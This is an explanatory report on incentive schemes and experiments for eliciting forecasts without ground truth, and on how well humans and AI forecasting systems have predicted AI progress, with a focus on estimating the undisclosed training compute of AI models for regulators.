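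Researchers once settled a prediction market on its own final prices. The market was about which scientific findings would replicate, and the replications were taking much longer than planned. Its prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that the traders had expected the real results to settle their bets, so the market's accuracy is weak evidence of how they would behave if they knew the final prices would settle them.

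### Markets that settle on evidence

Hossain and colleagues' evidence market, which pays for evidence as well as estimates, can also settle without outside confirmation. Its parameter b, which sets how much money is at stake, falls as good evidence accumulates, and this fall results in a payment to whoever submits the evidence.

Suppose b starts at $5,000, the price is 50%, and a trader submits a document good enough to lower b to $4,000. Even if the trader doesn't move the price, they receive $693 whichever way the market settles. For the same document, they would receive an average of $500 at a price of 80%, and $56 at 99%. Traders therefore earn the most for evidence when uncertainty is greatest, at a price of 50%. The sponsor's maximum loss is still the original $3,466.

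If no outside answer will arrive, the market settles once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence. A lottery then picks the winning answer, and answers supported by a larger share of the evidence have a better chance of winning. The lottery discourages traders from hiding evidence that hurts their bets, because if the best-supported answer always won, one withheld document could decide a close market.

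The guarantee of honesty is only approximate, and strengthening it makes the price less informative. Suppose the market settles after 100 pieces of evidence and the best-informed trader holds ten. The paper's formula gives the randomness the lottery needs to prevent this trader from shifting either answer's chance by more than five percentage points by withholding evidence. With that much randomness, the market settles on "yes" only 60% of the time if 70 of the 100 pieces support "yes", and only 73% of the time if all of them do. Hossain and colleagues point out that a sponsor can ignore the lottery and read the evidence directly, but then the market price adds little.

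Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports the models that answer correctly. Counting pieces of evidence works well there because the questions are all of the same kind. It would work badly for estimating training compute, where one authentic invoice for chips should outweigh nine articles that repeat a rumour.

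The paper also uses a language model to screen out forged, irrelevant and duplicate evidence. The model accepts or rejects each submission and explains why. Other participants can then bid money for the right to challenge the decision, and the winner writes a counter-argument. If the model reverses its decision, the challenger gets the money back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses it. The paper notes that the language model remains a single point of failure.

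When an outside event will settle the market, the paper suggests measuring the quality of evidence by how far it moves the language model's own probabilities. This could reward half-truths. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a seller with two facts. The first raises a buyer's estimate from 10% to 40%, and the second would bring it back down to 20%. A seller whose pay depends on how valuable the information looks to the buyer does better to reveal only the first. In an evidence market, a rival who knew the second fact could earn money by submitting it, but this doesn't help if only the seller knows it.

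Hossain and colleagues leave out the cost of obtaining evidence, and the payments may not cover it. In the example above, an analyst might upload a document they already own for $693. But a single submission at a price of 50% would have to lower b by about $14,400 for the evidence payment alone to cover $10,000 of new research.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) relies on choosing good forecasters. The organiser recruits people with strong records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth do best by trying to find the truth themselves.

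The paper illustrates the risk with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, each of these is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, the others can match that person only by doing it too. They will do so only if the prize is large enough to justify the work and they all believe that people who do it will reach the same answer.

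Private information is a harder problem. A forecaster who finds an obscure article should ignore it if the other team is unlikely to see it. The paper's solution is to use large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But if only a few engineers know a secret, each person's chance of learning it might be closer to 0.1%, and the other team would then miss it 95% of the time. A forecaster who learned the true training compute would usually earn more by reporting what outsiders believe.

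Karger and colleagues tested the method in two studies. In June 2021, they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities whose values would be known at the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. A second competed to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The control group could win prizes only by chance.

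The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring therefore did about as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure, and slightly worse on a second measure that used people's whole ranges instead of only their central estimates. The study was also cheap. Participants received $5 each, superforecasters received $25, and each of the three main groups had five $100 prizes. That comes to about $9,300, or $930 per question, excluding staff time and the superforecasters' prizes.

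But two features of the study made the task easier than estimating a secret. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the reciprocal group had to match forecasts that were rewarded for accuracy. If the amount of compute stayed secret, neither group could be rewarded that way. The typical participant in the reciprocal group also spent only 44 minutes on all ten questions, so the study doesn't show that the method can pay for expensive research.

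In the second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies would change the number. Each team was scored only against the other's forecasts. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But their combined median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September.

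The two teams had made the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring doesn't penalise shared mistakes. Two teams estimating the compute of a secret model could likewise agree closely and both be wrong by a factor of three. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

These results make the method more promising for ranking options than for estimating amounts, although even the rankings are hard to check. Later research also found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would have done relatively little, but several studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for forecasts of existential risk, where the answers may also come too late to reward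 the forecasters.

### Random audits

A regulator that can find out the truth for a few models doesn't have to rely on agreement between forecasters. Miller and colleagues note that someone who can check the answer independently could pay people for predicting what the check finds. The regulator can collect forecasts on many models, check a few at random, and pay only for the forecasts on those.

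Suppose analysts give probabilities that each of 20 models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The regulator picks two models at random, obtains their true figures, and pays each analyst $1,000 times their Brier score for each. Every model has a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so on average the analysts earn the same as if the regulator had checked all 20 and paid $100 times the score for each. Analysts therefore still expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they believe, and they can't profit by coordinating on a false answer.

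The selection has to be random and happen after the forecasts are in. If developers could choose whether to disclose, those far below the threshold might volunteer, and analysts would concentrate on the models they expected to be disclosed. The European Commission has the legal power to request this information, so it could run such a scheme if it trusted the answers or could verify them. It could use the same method for incident counts by inspecting the logs of a few randomly chosen companies.

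Audits make the analysts' pay riskier. In this example, research that is right 80% of the time raises an analyst's expected pay by $180 across the 20 models. But there is a 36% chance that the research is wrong on at least one of the two audited models, in which case the analyst earns less than someone who knew nothing and answered 50% for every model. More audits would reduce this risk, but a regulator that can cheaply get the truth for every model doesn't need the analysts.

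Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that adding peer prediction to random checks can make things worse, because it brings back the equilibria in which everyone gives the same uninformative answer. Random checks with a flat payment for unchecked forecasts avoid this problem but make the answer harder to keep secret. An analyst who knows their own forecast and the scoring rule can often work out from the payment whether the audited model was above the threshold.

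## Experiments that set crowds against costly investigations

In 2019, the team behind the forecasting platform Foretold tested something close to random audits with real people. A crowd predicted what a trusted researcher would conclude about a list of historical claims, and the researcher then investigated a random selection of them. If the crowd predicted well, one expert's time would cover many more questions.

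### Predicting a researcher's verdicts

The researcher was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, known for a blog series that checks claims in books. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of European industrialisation. One was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first guess, as a range of probabilities, at how accurate it would turn out to be.

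Nineteen forecasters then predicted what Van Nostrand would say after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. The team had recruited them through a mailing list, other forecasting platforms and events linked to effective altruism. They received a base payment, plus more if they beat the group's average forecast. They didn't know which claims she would check, so they had a reason to work on all ten.

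Van Nostrand spent six hours on eight randomly chosen claims. She could read the forecasters' sources and arguments, but the team had removed their probabilities and opinions. She changed none of her verdicts when she later saw the forecasts. She spent three more hours on each of two claims, and the team found her verdicts highly consistent.

The team then ran a similar exercise with crowdworkers from Positly, a website for small paid tasks. The workers received about $15 an hour, and the best three could earn a $35 bonus.

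*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports the results on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect. The 19 forecasters' average prediction scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to something that then happens. The crowdworkers and Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses both scored about −4, roughly the score for giving 5% to something that then happens.

The forecasters were accurate, but once the team had put a value on everyone's time, a forecast from the group cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Each dollar spent on the group reduced uncertainty about 72% as much as a dollar spent on her, so the group supplied about 87% as much information as she did. The return on the crowdworkers was negative, because the organisers would have done better to keep her first guesses.

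At these prices, using forecasts to audit fewer claims doesn't save money. If Van Nostrand charges $100 per claim, she could check 100 claims for $10,000. Forecasts on all 100, plus her checks on a random ten, would cost $13,000 and be less accurate. The forecasters could work in parallel and finish sooner, which might matter to an official with a deadline, but anyone who could find another investigator like Van Nostrand would do better to hire her.

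A smaller group might change this, since most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If the cost is proportional to the number of forecasters, using two instead of 19 would reduce the total to about $2,300. But the team wasn't sure why the later forecasts added so little. The first forecaster on most claims was also one of the best, and the later ones could see the running average and may have stuck too close to it.

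The team called the project an exploration and said that no single result was highly robust. They decided to add the crowdworkers only after the original experiment had ended. The crowdworkers put in less effort and didn't know whose verdicts they were predicting, so the gap between the groups probably exaggerates the difference in skill. In two earlier pilots, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, the forecasts had matched the verdicts poorly. Van Nostrand had also read the forecasters' arguments before she reached her verdicts, which may have moved her verdicts closer to their predictions. The scores measure only how well people predicted her verdicts, so forecasters could score well by matching any mistakes she made about British law.

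A commenter on the post argued that people with private information will worry that the judge won't find it. They then earn more by predicting the judge's mistake than by reporting what they know, as with reciprocal scoring. This problem is worse for secret quantities.

### Replication markets

Scientific replications offer a better test, because the answer doesn't depend on one person's judgement. A replication repeats a published study with new data to see whether the finding holds up. Replications are slow and expensive, so researchers have run markets in which traders bet on the results in advance. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues published an early test on psychology studies, in which market prices predicted the results better than a survey of the traders had.

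DARPA, the US military's research agency, later paid for replications across the social sciences in a programme called SCORE. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 test of markets on 30 of these replications, run before the results were public. The 97 active participants all had a PhD, were studying for one or taught at a university. They received the papers two days before trading began and had 12 hours to trade on five studies from one field.

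Some markets had only human traders, some had only simple computer programs trained on 402 earlier replications, and some had both. All used the logarithmic market scoring rule. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets generally matched or beat the programs alone, but they measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the price and the result, which is not a proper scoring rule. The mixed markets had an average error of 0.454, while giving every study a 100% chance of replicating would have produced an average error of 0.433.

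The Brier score is fairer. Researchers usually report it as the squared error itself, so lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The final prices in the paper give these results:

| Market | Studies | Price on the right side of 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 15 | 9 | 0.244 |
| People and programs | 30 | 16 | 0.246 |
| Programs only | 30 | 17 | 0.249 |

None of the markets did noticeably better than a forecast of 50% for every study. The programs priced all 30 studies above 60%, so they were right about the 17 that replicated and wrong about the other 13. With so few studies, a good market could have done this badly by chance, but these prices would have done little to help anyone decide which findings to trust.

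The participants may have had little reason to try harder. Each was paid $40 for taking part and given $25 to trade with in each of five markets. The organisers then picked one market at random, and participants kept only the money from that one. A fair number made no trades in some markets. In a survey, most said they had relied heavily on what they already believed about the claims, and some said they had no clear strategy.

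The six events had 214 participants, counting repeat participants each time. If all of them qualified for payment and broke even on average, the organisers paid out about $13,900, or $460 per study, excluding software and staff costs. This is probably far less than the cost of a replication, though an official could have guessed 50% for each study at no cost.

### Markets against polls

Neither experiment shows whether trading itself helps. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues tested this in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) by randomly assigning people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament to trade in a market or to submit probabilities in a "prediction poll", a tournament without trading. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll's forecasts. But polls of forecasters who worked in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts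 and to people with good records, and corrected the average for its usual bias.

For an overseer, this favours tournaments, but the organiser needs a record of who has forecast well, which takes many resolved questions to build.

### Automated forecasters against professionals

These experiments took a lot of people's time, but AI systems now make forecasts with very little of it. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournament series, programs that use language models compete with each other and with professional forecasters.

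*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results of the Spring 2026 tournament, which had 297 scored questions and 173 of these bots, 111 of them built by outsiders. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes, so bots had to forecast day and night.

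Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus used the other 198 questions to pick the ten best bots, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts. The bots scored −1.25 points per question against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes/no question, that score means the bots gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03, or about 18% less probability.

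The professionals were ahead on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot, so combining the bots' forecasts partly explains their near-tie with the professionals.

The gap was smaller still in the next tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26 points, far too close to zero to separate the teams. Only four of the ten professionals now beat every bot. But a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so combining a few good bots worked much better than combining all of them. Similarly, in the Van Nostrand experiment, the 19 forecasters were useful but the crowdworkers were worse than nothing.

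### How to read ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes/no questions. Each round has 250 "dataset questions", which a computer generates from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and 250 "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 Brier points in October 2025, and that the trend suggested AI would catch up in November 2026.

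It happened sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which no longer found a statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems built by Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard limited to dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above them.

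Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. The superforecasters had made their forecasts once, in July 2024, largely alone. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The AI systems have also answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time.

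This is a good objection, but FutureEval's results largely resolve it. In 2026, its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots, and the two groups again nearly tied. *Not So Fast* cited the professionals' large leads in every earlier Metaculus tournament as evidence in humans' favor, but those leads have since disappeared.

Good Judgment also objects that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little to do with what its clients need to know. Its earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a forecaster's worry that with so many AI systems under test, one will eventually exceed the human score by luck.

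The company's most serious charge is that the AI systems may be copying market prices, which would make them look like good forecasters if the market is accurate. Along with each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of over 423,000 forecasts, works out how far copying would get. ForecastBench reports scores on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. On 11 August 2026, the market-question scores were:

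| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9 |
| The institute's basic AI models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The institute's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better than the price, but no entry's lead was statistically significant after Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their written explanations, so copying the price is a poor reason to rank humans above Cassi's system. The possibility of copying does give good reason to doubt that most of the other systems would do well on a question with no market price.

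Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that suggests the same conclusion. The newspaper compared forecasts of US interest-rate decisions from an AI system, market prices and superforecasters. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s.

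The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the two-year-old scores.

### What an automated forecast costs

FutureEval's prize pool for Spring 2026 was $50,000, or about $168 for each of the 297 questions. This excludes the professionals' pay, staff time and the entrants' own spending. In a survey after the Fall 2025 tournament, the most successful bot makers reported spending about $1.40 per question on calls to language models, and the less successful half of the winners reported spending about $0.50.

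At $1.40 a question, a bot maker would have spent $416 over the Spring tournament. The average prize per outside bot was $450, which would leave only $34 for the time it took to build the bot. If all 111 outside bots had answered every question at a rate between about $0.50 and $1.40, their makers would have spent a total of $56 to $155 per question. A tournament that is inexpensive for its organizer can therefore shift much of its cost to the entrants. Some entrants presumably accept this because they want to advertise a product or enjoy the contest, but a regulator's tournament on chip purchases might not attract them.

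An overseer who already knew which ten bots were best could run them for about $14 per question at the higher rate, if their makers charged only for model calls. Commercial services also sell single forecasts. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 to estimate the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and estimated 7%. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. Their agreement is reassuring, but the forecasts can't be checked against the outcome until 2040.

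Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

| Source of estimates | Approximate cost per question | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster team | Thousands of dollars | Staff time to agree on the question |
| Replication market | $460 | Software, staff |
| FutureEval prizes | $168 | Entrants' costs, professionals' pay, staff |
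| Ten strong bots | $14 | Building the bots, any fee |
| One commercial AI forecast | $8 | Checking the answer |

Somebody also has to write the questions and decide the answers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch automated both jobs in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). Their system wrote 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolved them the following January. An expert checked a random 100 and found three that should have been cancelled and four that the system had resolved wrongly. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically cancelled about 8% of them.

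The expert needed 13 minutes to resolve each question, even with AI help. At that rate, resolving all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. At $60 an hour, each resolution would cost $13, more than the commercial forecast.

The savings may not extend to every kind of question an overseer asks. Officials often want a conditional forecast, such as how many incidents there would be if a particular rule passed. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters. Both human and automated forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

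### What changes when the number is secret

All these forecasters could look for public evidence, and most of their questions had answers that would soon become public. Without outside information, AI systems do much worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without search tools or prices. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models released in 2025 had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always forecasting the average rate of "yes" answers would have produced a score of 0.216.

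Estimating the training compute of an undisclosed model falls between that test and FutureEval. A bot can search company filings, satellite photographs of data centres and benchmark scores, but there may be no market price to start from, and none of these sources contains the decisive figure. If so, a bot that reads 212 sources in five minutes may only reach the same wide range as a good analyst, but much faster.

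Asking ten models instead of one may not narrow the range of an estimate much. Li and colleagues found that different models tended to make large errors on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.62 on recent events.

It would also be hard to identify which bots to trust. FutureEval chose its ten best using 198 questions with known answers, and far fewer than 198 developers have disclosed the compute of a frontier model. An organiser could test bots on the models whose compute is public, but the bots might look up the figure or reproduce it from their training data. Automatic question-writing doesn't help either, because Bosse and colleagues' system keeps only questions that it predicts a web search can resolve.

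The Van Nostrand experiment, with bots as the forecasters, is probably the design that transfers best. Epoch AI's analysts could estimate the compute of a random tenth of new models, and bots could predict what the analysts would say about all of them. At $8 per model, forecasts for 200 models would cost $1,600, plus the analysts' time on 20 models. The forecasts would show officials which models deserve a closer look without requiring developers to disclose anything. But the bots would learn to predict Epoch AI's estimates, including their errors. Epoch AI's benchmark-based method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that the bots put at 8 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be over California's threshold.

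## The record of forecasts of AI capabilities

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than estimates of a secret model's compute, because benchmark scores are eventually published. People have made such forecasts in organised tournaments and surveys since at least 2019, and many of the outcomes are now known. Most of the benchmark forecasts were too low, some by a wide margin.

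### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prize money. The 111 questions asked about benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of research papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Some answers were due within six months and others after more than six years.

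By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias in the forecasts, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in hardware and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though this could have been due to chance.

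This could mean that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lag, but Prieto was wary of that conclusion. Some of the hardware questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. On Metaculus's scale, a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers, and about 30% of the forecasts scored zero or below. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with closer deadlines or more forecasters, although even the least popular questions had about 25 forecasters.

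### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament with 169 participants from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

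By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
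| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The experts were even more optimistic on both questions.

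The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate forecasters gave much the same estimates of existential risk as the least accurate, so an official couldn't have used short-term accuracy to decide whose warnings about the distant future to believe.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. It recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

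Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table's starting scores for SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open.

| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
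| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On Cybench, respondents underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. Only a few dozen of them explained their forecasts, but Epoch AI's analysis suggests two reasons for the underestimate. Some respondents cited the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since these would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks.

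The respondents forecast higher scores on SWE-Bench Verified than models achieved. Several reasoned that companies worked especially hard on this test and that scores tend to climb quickly to the ceiling once they start rising. Epoch AI considers both arguments sensible and has no firm explanation of why scores stopped near 81%. Faulty questions probably account for only part of the gap between the forecasts and the results.

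The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many respondents had correctly argued that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat. But the higher rating also applied to a model that gave meaningful help to somebody with basic training, which they hadn't expected.

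Biology experts and superforecasters made a similar mistake in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. They badly underestimated how much language models could help people with biological work, predicting that a capability was years away when models already had it. This is worse for an overseer than an ordinary missed forecast because they were wrong about what models could already do.

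Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the next year's scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. A regulator would not have gotten better forecasts of those scores by relying on only one group.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. The survey is due to continue until 2028.

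Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, so it will take years to score them fully. But AI has already advanced faster than some of the forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The most sceptical quarter of experts put the chance at 30% or less. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

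In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

That jump looks larger than it was. As a reader pointed out in a comment, the set contained only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total, so only two of GPT-5.2's five had not been solved by any earlier model. With 15 problems, luck can easily move a score by ten points or more. Still, the experts had expected models to take five years to reach that score.

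The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

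In the same survey, the median expert expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that beats top professionals at nearly all desk work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050.

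Panelists have changed their views of how much AI will matter. The institute twice asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a survey from June and July 2026 that covers the possible benefits of AI but adds little on capabilities.

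### The latest scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, one of the panelists, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster would have done well by expecting whatever those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

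The table combines Todd's figures with the panel's.

| Quantity, for the end of 2026 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

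Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. But the AI Digest respondents had already correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025, a year sooner.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

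Even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, underestimated AI revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be bringing in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion. In most other respects, AI has progressed at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and was partly assessing his own work, so his ranking of the groups is less reliable than scores on a fixed list of questions would be. Progress was also unusually fast during those 18 months, which favours anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. But he is open about his own errors, and his conclusion about superforecasters matches the results of the 2022 tournament. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

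### Poor extrapolation

Some errors came from extending a trend badly or not extending it at all. Todd says he often treated progress as a fixed number of percentage points a year, so that a score that rose from 10% to 20% in one year would reach 30% in the next. But low benchmark scores tend to grow by a multiple. A rise from 2% to 4% then represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and the next score after 20% would be closer to 40%. Growth has to slow as scores approach 100%, and the AI Digest respondents may have overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified because they expected the slowdown to come later than it did.

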